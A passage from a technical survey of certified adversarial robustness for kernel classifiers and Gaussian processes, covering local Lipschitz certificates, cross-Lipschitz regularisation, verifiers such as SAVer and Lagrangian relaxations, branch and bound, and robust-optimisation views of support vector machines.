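g(x) ≤ −∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt ≤ ‖δ‖ ∫₀¹ ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖ dt ≤ ‖δ‖ L_j(R).

The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. For perturbations in other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces it, and the gradient norm changes accordingly. The third inequality replaces the average gradient norm on the path with the largest one in the ball, which contains the whole path. Hence ‖δ‖ is at least g(x)/L_j(R). The argument doesn't cover perturbations longer than R, so the guarantee for a given R is the smaller of R and this quotient. Since every R gives a valid guarantee, we can take the largest.

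Enlarging the ball can't lower the largest gradient in it, so the quotient never rises as R grows. The best R is the one that equals the quotient, and bisection finds it. As R goes to infinity, L_j(R) becomes the global Lipschitz constant and the theorem becomes the global rule. Brau and colleagues note that using the largest gradient over all inputs is another way to derive the certificate that Lipschitz-bounded networks now use. For images, the maximum only has to cover the part of the ball where all pixel values are valid, which can increase the certified radius.

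### How much a local constant helps

The case for a local constant was that a good classifier should be nearly flat except at class boundaries. The function tanh(10x) is close to that ideal, since it is almost exactly −1 on the left and +1 on the right, with a slope of 10 at x = 0. The point x = 1 is at distance 1 from the boundary. The global rule divides a margin of 1 by a slope of 10 and certifies a radius of 0.1 there, while Theorem 2.1 certifies 0.83, because the ball around x = 1 can grow until it reaches the steep part of the function.

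The gain can also be tiny. For the bump exp(−x²) − 0.5 at x = 0, the true distance to the boundary is 0.83, the global slope gives 0.58, and the local one gives 0.60. The gradient is zero at the peak, but any ball big enough to be useful contains the steep part of the curve, and the theorem applies the largest slope in the ball to the whole path. This last step of the proof causes all of the remaining loss, because dividing the margin by the average slope between the peak and the boundary, which is 0.60, would give the exact distance.

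Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) reply to the argument for local constants in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. They prove that for any finite set of inputs that a classifier certifies at radius ε with its local constants, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those inputs and certifies them all at ε with its global constant. Inputs with different predictions must lie more than 2ε apart, so one can build a score that rises linearly with the distance from a boundary halfway between them. In the tanh example, f(x) = x has the same decision boundary and a slope of 1 everywhere, so the global rule certifies the exact distance of 1. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) extends the idea from finite sets to entire decision boundaries. Every boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce has some implementation for which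 the global certificate at ε covers every robust input.

So a global constant is weak because of how a particular function produces its boundary. Knowing this is little help to someone whose classifier is already trained, and Leino and colleagues caution that training may not easily find the better function. A Gaussian kernel adds a further obstacle, because every function in its RKHS is smooth and a distance to a boundary usually has kinks.

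### Bounding the gradient of a Gaussian kernel classifier

To use the theorem, we need an upper bound on L_j(R). For a Gaussian kernel classifier, let β_r be the difference between the weights that classes j and c give to training point x_r. The gradient difference at y is a weighted sum of the gradients of n bumps, and its squared length is a double sum over training points:

4γ² Σ_r Σ_s β_r β_s ⟨y − x_r, y − x_s⟩ exp(−γ‖y − x_r‖² − γ‖y − x_s‖²).

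Maximising this expression over the ball is a hard non-convex problem. Hein and Andriushchenko avoid it by bounding each of the n² terms separately. Lemma 2.1 finds the exact range of the inner product and of the exponential as y moves through the ball. It is easiest to follow with the midpoint z of x_r and x_s, because both quantities depend on y only through its distance from z:

⟨y − x_r, y − x_s⟩ = ‖y − z‖² − ‖x_r − x_s‖²/4,

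‖y − x_r‖² + ‖y − x_s‖² = 2‖y − z‖² + ‖x_r − x_s‖²/2.

Inside the ball, ‖y − z‖ is at most ‖x − z‖ + R. It is at least ‖x − z‖ − R, or zero if the ball contains z. The upper bound gives the largest inner product and the smallest exponential, and the lower bound gives the reverse.

Proposition 2.1 then bounds each term according to the sign of β_rβ_s. If β_rβ_s is positive, the term needs an upper bound, which is the largest inner product times the largest exponential, or times the smallest exponential if the largest inner product is negative. If β_rβ_s is negative, the term needs a lower bound, which is the smallest inner product times the smallest exponential, or times the largest exponential if the smallest inner product is negative. Adding everything up, taking the square root and multiplying by 2γ gives a bound on L_j(R).

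At R = 0 this bound equals the true gradient norm. It grows without limit as R increases, because the largest inner products grow like R² while the largest exponentials do not shrink. The true Lipschitz constant never exceeds √(2γ) times the norm of f_c − f_j, so the norm bound is tighter once R is large enough.

### How the separate bounds lose cancellations

Hein and Andriushchenko say that the bound is not very tight, and they attribute this to the elementwise treatment of the sum. For example, if two training points coincide and have weights 1 and −1, the function is zero everywhere. Yet with γ = 0.02, x at distance 5 from the pair and R = 1, the proposition gives an upper bound of 0.22 on the slope, while even a single bump of weight 1 is never steeper than 0.12.

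The bound is loose for two reasons. First, it pairs the largest inner product with the largest exponential, although they occur at opposite ends of the range. This can be avoided because each term depends only on ‖y − z‖, so one-variable calculus gives its exact maximum and minimum. Using these values cuts the allowed slope from 0.22 to 0.05. Second, the bound combines extremes that different terms reach at different points y, while a real gradient is evaluated at one point. Bounding the individual terms more tightly cannot fix this.

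The next table compares certificates for two earlier examples with training points spaced 5 apart on a line. It gives the radii for the first point of the pair with γ = 0.02 and for the middle point of the three with alternating labels and γ = 0.002.

| | Two points | Three points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance to the boundary | 2.50 | 3.49 |
| Theorem 2.1 with the exact local constant | 2.24 | 2.47 |
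| Angular radius from the RKHS norm | 2.34 | 0.55 |
| Theorem 2.1 with Proposition 2.1 | 1.59 | 0.29 |

With three points, the theorem still gives a good certificate, but the proposition's bound on the slope is far too loose. Fitting alternating labels with such a wide kernel takes a weight of 411 in the middle and −215 on each side. At the middle point, the two outer bumps have opposite slopes of magnitude 4.1, which cancel exactly. If y moves to the right, one slope grows and the other shrinks, but they still nearly cancel. The proposition misses this cancellation because it bounds the slope of the right-hand bump as if y had moved left and that of the left-hand bump as if y had moved right. In a ball of radius 0.29 the true slope never exceeds 0.05, but the bound is 3.5, about 72 times as large. Replacing the bound on each term with that term's exact maximum would enlarge the certified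 radius by only about 2 percent.

Near-cancelling weights also weaken the norm certificate, but less, because αᵀKα sums all the products with their signs before any bound is applied. In both examples the norm certificate gives the larger radius with a fraction of the computation. This need not hold for every classifier, and anyone who has computed both radii can use the larger.

### Cost per input

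The double sum has n² terms. The 60,000 training images of MNIST give 3.6 billion pairs, or half as many using the symmetry between r and s, and the sum must be recomputed for every value of R that the bisection tries. Ten bisection steps take 36 billion evaluations for one test image, while classifying that image takes 60,000 kernel values. The inner products between training points can be stored, but everything else must be recomputed for each image because the ranges depend on x and R.

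The norm certificate needs a similar sum over pairs, but only once per classifier. After that, the radius follows from the scores. Hein and Andriushchenko trained kernel classifiers with many parameter settings but computed certified radii only for the best setting of each method because of the computation required.

### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation

The theorem suggests how to train for a larger radius: increase the margins and reduce the gradient differences. Ordinary training already does the first. The cross-entropy loss, which is the multi-class version of the logistic loss, depends only on differences between scores and falls as the correct class pulls ahead. For the second, Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty on the squared gradient differences at the n training points, averaged over all pairs of the K classes:

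Ω(f) = (1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖².

Hein and Andriushchenko call this cross-Lipschitz regularisation. Adding the same function to every class score changes neither the loss nor the penalty, so the penalty doesn't restrict the harmless steepness that all the scores share. The usual kernel penalty, the sum of the scores' squared RKHS norms, does restrict it.

For kernel classifiers the training problem stays convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The gradient at a fixed point x_i is linear in the weights α, so its squared length is convex in α, and so is a sum of such terms. The cross-entropy loss is also convex in α, because it is convex in the scores and the scores are linear in α. This argument fails for neural networks because their gradients are not linear in the weights.

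Hein and Andriushchenko overstate their case when they argue that the RKHS norm is a poor penalty for this purpose because it also penalises higher derivatives, which they consider irrelevant to robustness. Their theorem divides by the largest gradient in a ball around x, and the second derivative determines how quickly the gradient can grow away from x. For example, the function exp(−γx²) − 0.5 has zero gradient at x = 0 for every γ, so a gradient penalty at that point is zero. Yet the decision changes at a distance of √(ln 2/γ), which approaches zero as γ grows.

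A reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko had found adversarial examples at inputs where the gradient was small, and noted that penalising derivatives was already a well-known way to regularise networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* lists the same two drawbacks for gradient penalties in general: they often act only locally, and repeated differentiation takes a lot of computation. For neural networks, *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) later replaced the gradient at a point with a proved bound over a neighbourhood, and trained the network to make that bound tight.

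### The kernel experiment on MNIST

Hein and Andriushchenko tested their method on the standard split of MNIST, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. All classifiers used a Gaussian kernel and the cross-entropy loss. One had no penalty, another the usual penalty on the RKHS norm, and the third the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The paper's table labels the second an SVM, but with this loss it is kernel logistic regression. They tried four values of the bandwidth parameter γ (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 divided by ρ², where ρ is the mean distance from a training image to its 40 nearest neighbours) and four penalty strengths for each method. They reported the settings with the lowest test error, which would normally favour the results slightly, but choosing the settings on 10,000 held-out training images led to the same choice.

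Hein and Andriushchenko computed the certified radius using Theorem 2.1 with Proposition 2.1 and a binary search over R. To compute the attack radius, they replaced the classifier with its linear approximation at x and found the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the approximation's decision while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. This takes little more time than sorting the pixels. Because the real classifier is not linear, they then used binary search to adjust the required change in score until the perturbed image lay on the true decision boundary.

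The ratios in the last column come from dividing the two averages.

| Penalty | Test error | Mean attack radius | Mean certified radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 | 65 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 | 33 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 | 69 |

The largest average certificate, 0.058, corresponds to changing a single pixel by 15 of its 255 brightness steps. The attack needed a perturbation 33 times as large on the same classifier. The two penalties differ in test error by four images out of 10,000, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

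Which penalty is better depends on the measure of robustness. Compared with the norm penalty, the cross-Lipschitz penalty increased the attack radius by 63 percent but reduced the certified radius by 22 percent. The norm penalty gave the smallest attack radius of the three and the largest certified radius. The paper's introduction says that cross-Lipschitz regularisation improves both the guarantees and the resistance to attack, but for kernels this is true only in comparison with no penalty.

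A plausible reason is that the norm penalty discourages large weights that nearly cancel, for which the bound in Proposition 2.1 is loosest. The cross-Lipschitz penalty only concerns gradients after cancellation, so it could make a classifier flatter while making its certificate worse. Hein and Andriushchenko did not test this, though they attribute the weakness of the kernel guarantees to the loose bound.

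The attack radii are somewhat suspect too. The attack takes its direction from the gradient at x, and the cross-Lipschitz penalty flattens the classifier at such points, so part of the increase from 1.91 to 3.12 may mean that the attack got worse at finding short perturbations. The altered images suggest that part of the improvement is real. For one image of a 1, the attack changed the norm-penalised classifier's prediction to 7 with a perturbation of size 1.2. It needed a perturbation of size 3.5 to change the cross-Lipschitz classifier's prediction, which became 8, and Hein and Andriushchenko judge that this altered image does lie between a 1 and an 8. If they are right, no classifier should be much more robust than the cross-Lipschitz classifier at this image.

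### Networks with one hidden layer

The paper applies the same method to neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The activation is a smooth version of ReLU, since the theorem requires continuous gradients. The squared gradient difference is again a double sum, here over pairs of hidden units, and Proposition 2.2 bounds it term by term. There are about a million pairs, while the kernel classifier has about 3,400 times as many.

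The network bound levels off as R grows instead of increasing without limit. The inner products between the weight vectors of two units do not depend on the input, so only the slopes of the two activations vary over the ball, and these lie between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko report stronger guarantees for the networks than for the kernel classifiers, and describe them as not too far from the attack radii.

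Hein and Andriushchenko used the networks to measure what the local Lipschitz constant contributes compared with a global bound. The global bound is the norm of the difference between two output weight vectors, multiplied by the largest singular value of the first-layer weight matrix. The table gives the average ratio of the global certified radius to the local one. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay penalises the squared weights.

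| Regularisation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local radius was larger in every case, from less than 1.5 times as large on MNIST without regularisation to nearly eight times as large on CIFAR-10 with dropout. Both radii come from computable bounds, however, and some of the advantage arises because the global bound overestimates the true global constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates suggest that this share can be large, since they put the true global and local constants only 13 percent apart for a different network. Global constants have since proved useful for deep networks trained to keep them small, such as those of Leino and colleagues, although Hein and Andriushchenko had concluded that they would be too coarse.

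On MNIST, cross-Lipschitz regularisation improved both the attack radii and the certified radii of the networks, with similar or lower test error. Random rotations and crops of the training images did not make the networks more robust, which Hein and Andriushchenko found surprising. Adversarial training, in which half of each batch consisted of adversarial examples, improved both radii.

The results on harder data were mixed. On CIFAR-10, cross-Lipschitz regularisation with augmented training images did well on test error and attack radius, but it did not clearly improve the certificates. The authors suspect that a network with one hidden layer is too weak for this dataset. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, dropout was clearly more accurate than weight decay and cross-Lipschitz regularisation and had similar attack radii, but its certified radii were slightly smaller.

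Finally, they trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation made training ten times slower and slightly reduced accuracy, but the attack radius was two to three times as large as with weight decay and dropout. The evidence for this improvement comes only from the attack. They had no certificate for a network of that depth, because the computation their bound requires grows rapidly with each added layer.

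## Verification methods that are tighter but slower

The norm certificate and the local gradient bound both divide the margin by an upper bound on the slope. A verifier instead bounds the score directly. It computes a lower bound on the margin over a region of allowed perturbations around x. If this bound is positive, no perturbation in the region can change the decision. A negative bound is inconclusive, because it may be loose. Repeating the test for regions of different sizes gives a certified radius.

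The bound depends on the actual weights and training points, so it can account for kernel bumps that cancel. The region can also be any box, with a separate range for each pixel. The ℓ∞ perturbations of size at most δ form exactly such a box, so there is no need to start from an ℓ2 radius and divide by √d.

### Intervals and affine forms

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) uses abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of computer programs. The technique runs a computation on a whole set of inputs at once. If the exact set of results is too complicated to describe, it uses a larger, simpler set that contains all of them. The paper's tool, SAVer, describes sets in two ways.

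The simpler description of the perturbed images gives each pixel an interval from x_j − δ to x_j + δ, cut off at 0 and 1. For a Gaussian kernel, these intervals give a range for the squared distance to each training point, and applying the exponential gives a range for the kernel value. For a polynomial kernel, they give a range for the inner product, which is then raised to a power. Each range can be exact, since a pixel occurs only once in each distance or inner product. Summing the kernel terms loses precision, as in Proposition 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko, because each term may reach its extreme at a different perturbed image.

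The second description, the reduced affine form, keeps track of which pixel each variation comes from. It writes a quantity as

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + a_dε_d + a_rε_r,

where every ε lies between −1 and 1. Pixel j starts as x_j + δε_j. If x ranges over [−c, c], interval arithmetic gives x − x the range [−2c, 2c], but the affine form gives cε − cε = 0. Sums are exact. Products and exponentials are not linear in the ε's, so SAVer approximates them by a linear expression and adds the largest possible error to a_r. Ordinary affine arithmetic would introduce a new error symbol for every support vector (a training point with nonzero weight). The reduced form has a single error symbol, which saves memory and time, but errors can then only add up and never cancel.

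Ranzato and Zanella give an example with two inputs, four support vectors and the kernel ⟨x, x′⟩². The region is the square of half-width 1 around the point (5, 1), where the score is 1.64. One of the four terms is a multiple of (8x₁ + 7x₂)². Its interval calculation is

(8·[4, 6] + 7·[0, 2])² = [32, 62]² = [1024, 3844].

Adding the four weighted intervals and the offset gives a score between −9.2 and 12.7, which includes both signs and so doesn't prove that the decision is safe. In affine form, the same term is (47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂)². Its linear part, 752ε₁ + 658ε₂, largely cancels against the linear parts of the other terms. Only the remainder (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)², which lies between 0 and 225, goes into the error. The final range is about 0.1 to 3.3, compared with a true range of 0.9 to 2.3. It is entirely positive, so the decision is safe. The paper gives 0.20 to 3.07 because its error terms for three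 of the squares are too small.

Intervals certify a larger radius at some points, and the affine form does at others. For the earlier pair of training points with γ = 0.02, intervals certify the exact radius of 2.50, because moving towards the other point is the worst case for both bumps. The affine form certifies 2.07. For the middle of the three points with alternating labels, where the large weights nearly cancel, intervals certify only 0.12 and the affine form certifies 1.05. For the same point, the norm certificate gave 0.55 and the exact distance is 3.49. SAVer computes both ranges and keeps their intersection. It also rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

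For a linear binary classifier, intervals are exact if one first adds up the support vectors into a single weight per pixel. The signs of the weights then determine the worst image in the box.

### SAVer on images

Ranzato and Zanella trained support vector machines on up to 60,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. For ten classes, they trained 45 binary classifiers, one for each pair, and chose the class with the most wins. Their verifier, SAVer, counts the wins each class is certain to have and the wins it might have. It certifies a class whose certain wins outnumber the possible wins of every other class.

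This counting loses precision even if every binary verifier is exact. Suppose that class 1 beats classes 2 and 3 throughout the region, and at each point also beats either class 4 or class 5, but not always the same one. Class 1 has at least three wins at every point, but the method counts only two, because only the wins over classes 2 and 3 hold throughout the region.

The Gaussian kernel had the largest share of provably robust inputs. The next table shows results for the first 100 MNIST test images, along with results for DeepPoly, a neural network verifier that also uses abstract interpretation. Ranzato and Zanella read the DeepPoly figures off published charts.

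| ℓ∞ perturbation | SAVer, Gaussian kernel | SAVer, polynomial of degree 9 | DeepPoly, adversarially trained network | DeepPoly, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

Each verifier ran on its own models, so the table does not show that SAVer is the better verifier. The networks may be less robust, or DeepPoly's bounds may be looser.

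Hein and Andriushchenko's earlier certificates for kernel classifiers on MNIST had a best average ℓ2 radius of 0.058, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.002. SAVer certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.030, nearly eight brightness steps, for every image tested with a Gaussian kernel. Differences between the classifiers may explain part of this fifteenfold gain, but it suggests that the earlier guarantees were weak in large part because of the proof method.

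SAVer can also handle perturbations that no useful ℓ2 certificate could cover. In one test, the attacker could set the pixels in a frame around the image to any values. A frame two pixels wide has 208 pixels, so turning it from black to white changes the image by 14.4 in ℓ2 norm, far above the average attack radii of about 2 to 3 that Hein and Andriushchenko found on MNIST. SAVer proved robustness to such frames more often on MNIST, where the border holds little information, than on Fashion-MNIST.

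Verification took a few milliseconds per image with intervals and at most half a second with affine forms. Computation grows only linearly with the number of support vectors, so SAVer can be much faster than the local gradient bound, though it is slower than the norm certificate.

Classifiers trained on more images had a smaller share of provably robust inputs. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, which they say makes the classifier more vulnerable. But looser bounds could produce the same trend, because more training images usually mean more support vectors, and SAVer then adds the separate extremes of more terms.

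### Lagrangian duality

Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, start from the exact problem for a binary classifier with predicted label y:

minimise y f(x′) subject to |x′_j − x_j| ≤ δ for every pixel j.

Instead of solving it, they look for a lower bound on the minimum, which proves robustness if it is positive.

These methods first express the classifier as a neural network. For a Gaussian kernel, the first layer computes the squared difference between x′ and each support vector at each pixel. The next layer adds up the squares for each support vector and applies the exponential, and the output is the weighted sum of these kernel values. With 1,000 support vectors and 784 pixels, the first layer has 784,000 units.

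The relaxation treats the values in each layer as free variables, each limited to an interval, instead of computing them from the layer before. It replaces each equation between layers with a penalty. For example, u = h(z) becomes the penalty λ(u − h(z)), where the multiplier λ can be any real number. For an actual image x′, all the equations hold, so the penalties are zero and the objective equals y f(x′). The relaxed problem also allows combinations of values that no image could produce, so its minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum. Any choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid lower bound, and finding one choice with a positive bound proves that y f(x′) is positive for every allowed image x′.

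Once the multipliers are fixed, the relaxed problem splits into many easy one-variable problems. Liu and colleagues improve the multipliers step by step with a subgradient method, which adapts gradient ascent to functions with kinks, and stop as soon as the bound is positive. Even the best multipliers may leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum.

On the two small examples, the best multipliers certify radii of 2.50 and 1.05, which match the better of SAVer's two descriptions in each case. The second radius is far below 3.49 because the relaxation can combine one kernel value from an input that has moved away from the middle point with other kernel values from an input that has not moved.

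Liu and colleagues compared their verifier with SAVer on binary classifiers for four pairs of classes: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. They used the first 100 test images for each pair and the same training parameters as Ranzato and Zanella. The two verifiers certified the same share of images for linear kernels. Liu and colleagues' verifier did as well as SAVer or slightly better for polynomial kernels, and clearly better on all four pairs for Gaussian kernels. The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in charts.

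They concede that their method has no speed advantage. They don't report the time per image, but they allowed the subgradient method up to 10.35 million steps. The method handles only two classes. Extending it to more would require repeating the search for each pair of classes or finding a better way to combine the pairs.

### Bounding a Gaussian process over a box

A Gaussian process classifier treats the score as uncertain. At each input it has a mean score μ and a variance v, and it converts them into a class probability. With a common choice of link function, the probability of the first class is

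Φ(μ / √(c + v)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and c is a positive constant. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel functions, like the score of a support vector machine.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) finds the range of this probability over a box. To bound the mean, it replaces each Gaussian exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) with a linear function of the squared distance. The exponential curve is convex, so a tangent bounds it from below and a chord joining the curve's values at the smallest and largest squared distances bounds it from above. The lower bound on the mean uses the tangent for terms with positive weights and the chord for terms with negative weights. The resulting sum is a quadratic function of x with no products of different pixels, so minimising it only requires finding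 the lowest point of one parabola per pixel. The paper's Proposition 2 has a sign error at this step. The minimum is −U(−b), not U(b), where U computes a maximum and b lists the slopes of the lines.

All the terms in this bound share the same x, so both their linear and quadratic parts can cancel. The only loss comes from replacing a curve with a line. In the two small one-dimensional examples, the bound certifies 2.49 and 3.44, against exact distances of 2.50 and 3.49, but Patanè and colleagues did not compare it with SAVer on images. The bound uses nothing specific to Gaussian processes and would also work for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.

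Bounding the variance takes more work. An upper bound requires solving a convex quadratic program. A lower bound requires solving an NP-hard problem, so the method relaxes it and solves 2N + 1 linear programs for N training points, or 2,001 for 1,000 images. The lowest possible probability then combines the lowest mean with the largest variance if that mean is positive, and with the smallest variance if it is negative.

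With two classes and a threshold of one half, the decision depends only on the sign of the mean, because Φ exceeds one half exactly when μ is positive. Patanè and colleagues criticize earlier guarantees by Smith and co-authors (2019) for limiting the number of changed inputs and considering only the mean. The second criticism is weaker for binary decisions, where ignoring the variance loses nothing, but the variance still affects how far the probability can move. Patanè and colleagues also distinguish their result from a bound by Cardelli and co-authors (2019) on the probability that a function drawn from the Gaussian process changes by more than a set amount near an input.

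### Branch and bound

A single bound over a large box may be too loose. Patanè and colleagues therefore split the box and bound each part separately, a method known as branch and bound. To find the lowest probability in a box, it repeats these steps:

1. Take the part with the smallest lower bound and recompute its bounds on the mean, variance and probability.
2. Evaluate the classifier at a point in that part. The true minimum cannot be higher than this value.
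3. If the gap between the two numbers is larger than a chosen tolerance, cut the part in half along one coordinate and return both halves to the list.

The search stops when the best value found and the smallest lower bound differ by no more than the tolerance. It can also stop earlier and still give valid bounds. Certifying a decision only requires showing that the probability does not cross one half.

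The search always ends because the bounds become exact as the parts shrink. Over a short enough range, the exponential is almost a straight line, so the chord and the tangent nearly coincide, and the mean and variance hardly change within the part. For any tolerance, then, parts below a certain size need no further splitting, and repeated halving reaches that size after finitely many cuts. SAVer's intervals would also become exact with enough splits of the box.

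Halving the range of each of d pixels once produces 2^d parts, which is 1,024 for 10 pixels and about 10^236 for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Skipping parts that cannot contain the minimum often saves work, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of pixels that can change. With more than two classes, the method also has to divide the space of possible scores into a grid, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of classes too.

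### Ten pixels at a time

Patanè and colleagues reduced the images to 14 × 14 pixels and trained on 1,000 of them. Their binary classifiers reached about 98 percent accuracy on the digits 3 and 8, and 90 percent on T-shirts and shirts. In the examples they analyse in detail, they let only 10 of the 196 pixels change, which they chose using SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive parts of an image. The largest problem in which every input could change was a spam filter with 11 features.

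*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, tested two digits. The attacker could change 10 pixels chosen by SIFT in an 8, and the three pixels to which the classifier was most sensitive in a 3. Branch and bound found adversarial examples for both digits, but a gradient-based attack found none, even when the chosen pixels could take any value. The attack failed because it relied on a linear approximation of a strongly curved function.

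Blaas and colleagues also measured how far the class probability could move for 50 test inputs per dataset, using two approximations to the Gaussian process, Laplace and expectation propagation. On the digits, the range was about five times narrower with expectation propagation, which was also closer to a more accurate reference calculation. The narrower range, which they describe as greater robustness, does not by itself mean that the decision boundary is farther away. A classifier that gave every input a probability close to one half would have a very narrow range but could still change its decision after a tiny perturbation.

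Patanè and colleagues suggest saving time with sparse approximations, which base the classifier on a few hundred representative points. These shorten the sums in each bound but do not reduce the number of parts the search may have to examine.

| Method | What it bounds | Can it be made exact? | Cost | Largest image problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVer | Scores over a box | For linear binary classifiers; others would need splitting | At most 0.5 seconds per image | 10 classes, all 784 pixels |
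| Lagrangian dual | Lowest binary score over a box | For linear kernels; otherwise a gap may remain | Up to 10.35 million steps | 2 classes, all 784 pixels |
| Branch and bound for Gaussian processes | Class probability over a box | Yes, to any chosen tolerance | Exponential in the number of changed pixels | 2 classes, 10 of 196 pixels |

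## Training kernel classifiers for smoothness and robustness

The certificates so far apply to a classifier that is already trained, but training determines how large the certified radius can be. Training a support vector machine already helps enlarge the radius given by the norm certificate, which depends on the ratio of the margin to the RKHS norm. The hinge loss pushes the margins of the training points up to 1, and the penalty keeps the norm small. Later methods target robustness more directly, by letting an adversary move the training points or by limiting the slope of the score.

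### Support vector machines and robust optimisation

Robust optimisation means minimising the largest loss that an adversary can cause. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a support vector machine solves such a problem. Their adversary shifts the feature vector of each training point x_i by a vector d_i, and the lengths of all the shifts add up to at most c. The robust problem is to choose f and the offset b so as to minimise

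max over shifts of Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(f(x_i) + ⟨f, d_i⟩ + b)).

If no function in the RKHS separates the two classes of training points, this problem has the same solutions as minimising

c‖f‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(f(x_i) + b)).

The usual support vector machine penalises ‖f‖² instead of ‖f‖, but the two give the same classifiers once the penalty strength changes to match.

The proof starts from Cauchy–Schwarz, which implies that a shift of length ‖d_i‖ lowers a score by at most ‖f‖‖d_i‖. The hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls, so the adversary can add at most c‖f‖ to the total loss. The adversary reaches this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, where the hinge loss is already rising at its full rate. Such a point always exists when the classes are not separable.

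The condition rules out the most common case, because a Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that c‖f‖ is only an upper bound on the adversary's gain when the points are separable. The equivalence still holds, however, as long as no function separates the training points by a feature-space margin of more than c. With a wider margin, some function can reach zero robust loss by scaling up its scores, but this also increases the norm penalty. For the earlier pair of training points 5 apart with γ = 0.02, this happens for every c below 0.44.

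The budget is also shared across the whole training set. If the adversary could shift each of n points by c, the same argument would give a penalty of up to nc‖f‖. Xu and colleagues consider that too conservative for ordinary noise, which rarely moves every point in its worst direction. An attacker at test time, however, has a full budget for each image, so the equivalence is of little help in deciding how strong the penalty should be against adversarial examples.

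The same idea can explain why support vector machines generalise. The proof divides the input space into small cells and pairs each test point with a training point of the same class in the same cell, treating the test point as a shifted copy of the training point. As the dataset grows, almost every test point can be paired, and the norm penalty bounds the difference in loss within each pair. This argument works only in the limit of infinite data. With cells of diagonal 1, the space of 784-pixel images has 28^784 cells, far more than any real dataset could fill.

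### Feature shifts that no input can produce

An attacker changes pixels, and for a Gaussian kernel a change of size r moves the feature vector by at most

D(r) = √(2(1 − exp(−γr²))).

A classifier that withstands every feature shift of length D(r) therefore withstands every input perturbation of size r. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claim that the two kinds of perturbation are equally powerful for kernels that decrease with distance. Their Theorem 14 states that

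max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ⟨f, φ(x − δ)⟩ = max over ‖d‖ ≤ D(r) of ⟨f, φ(x) + d⟩.

This equation is false, and the function f = φ(x) is a counterexample. The left side is the largest value of k(x, x − δ), which is k(x, x) = 1. On the right side, d can point in the same direction as φ(x), which gives 1 + D(r). With γ = 0.02 and r = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.20.

The gap also exists for an attacker who wants to lower the score. An input perturbation of size 1 can reduce this function from 1 to 0.98, while a feature shift of the corresponding length reduces it to 0.80, a drop ten times as large.

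The mistake is in the half of the proof that is meant to show that the left side is at least as large as the right. It assumes that every vector in the RKHS is a limit of feature vectors, when in general it is only a limit of weighted sums of them. All feature vectors of a Gaussian kernel have length 1, so no sequence of them can converge to 1.20 φ(x). A certificate needs only the other half of the proof, which is correct. Training against feature shifts protects against input perturbations, but it also guards against shifts that no input can produce.

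Even this one-sided protection depends on a kernel distance that shrinks as inputs approach each other. Xu and colleagues give an extreme counterexample, the kernel that equals 1 when x = x′ and 0 otherwise. Any two different inputs are √2 apart in feature space, however close they are. A support vector machine with this kernel can fit its training set perfectly but assigns every new input to the same class.

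### Adversarial features

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, give the adversary a separate budget δ for each training point. They study regression, where the aim is to predict a number y, and minimise

(1/n) Σ max over ‖d_i‖ ≤ δ of (y_i − ⟨f, φ(x_i) + d_i⟩)².

If the adversary perturbed the inputs themselves, finding the worst perturbation would be a non-convex search for every training point. In feature space, the answer is a formula. As d_i varies, ⟨f, d_i⟩ takes every value between −δ‖f‖ and δ‖f‖, and the worst choice pushes the prediction further from y_i. The objective becomes

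(1/n) Σ (|y_i − f(x_i)| + δ‖f‖)²,

which is convex in f.

Multiplying out the square gives the average squared error, plus δ²‖f‖², plus 2δ‖f‖ times the average absolute error. Kernel ridge regression has only the first two terms. The third strengthens the penalty when the errors are large, as they are on noisy data.

The training algorithm makes the effect visible. It alternates between solving a weighted kernel ridge regression and updating the weights. At each update, the ridge penalty becomes

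δ² + δ × (average absolute error) / ‖f‖,

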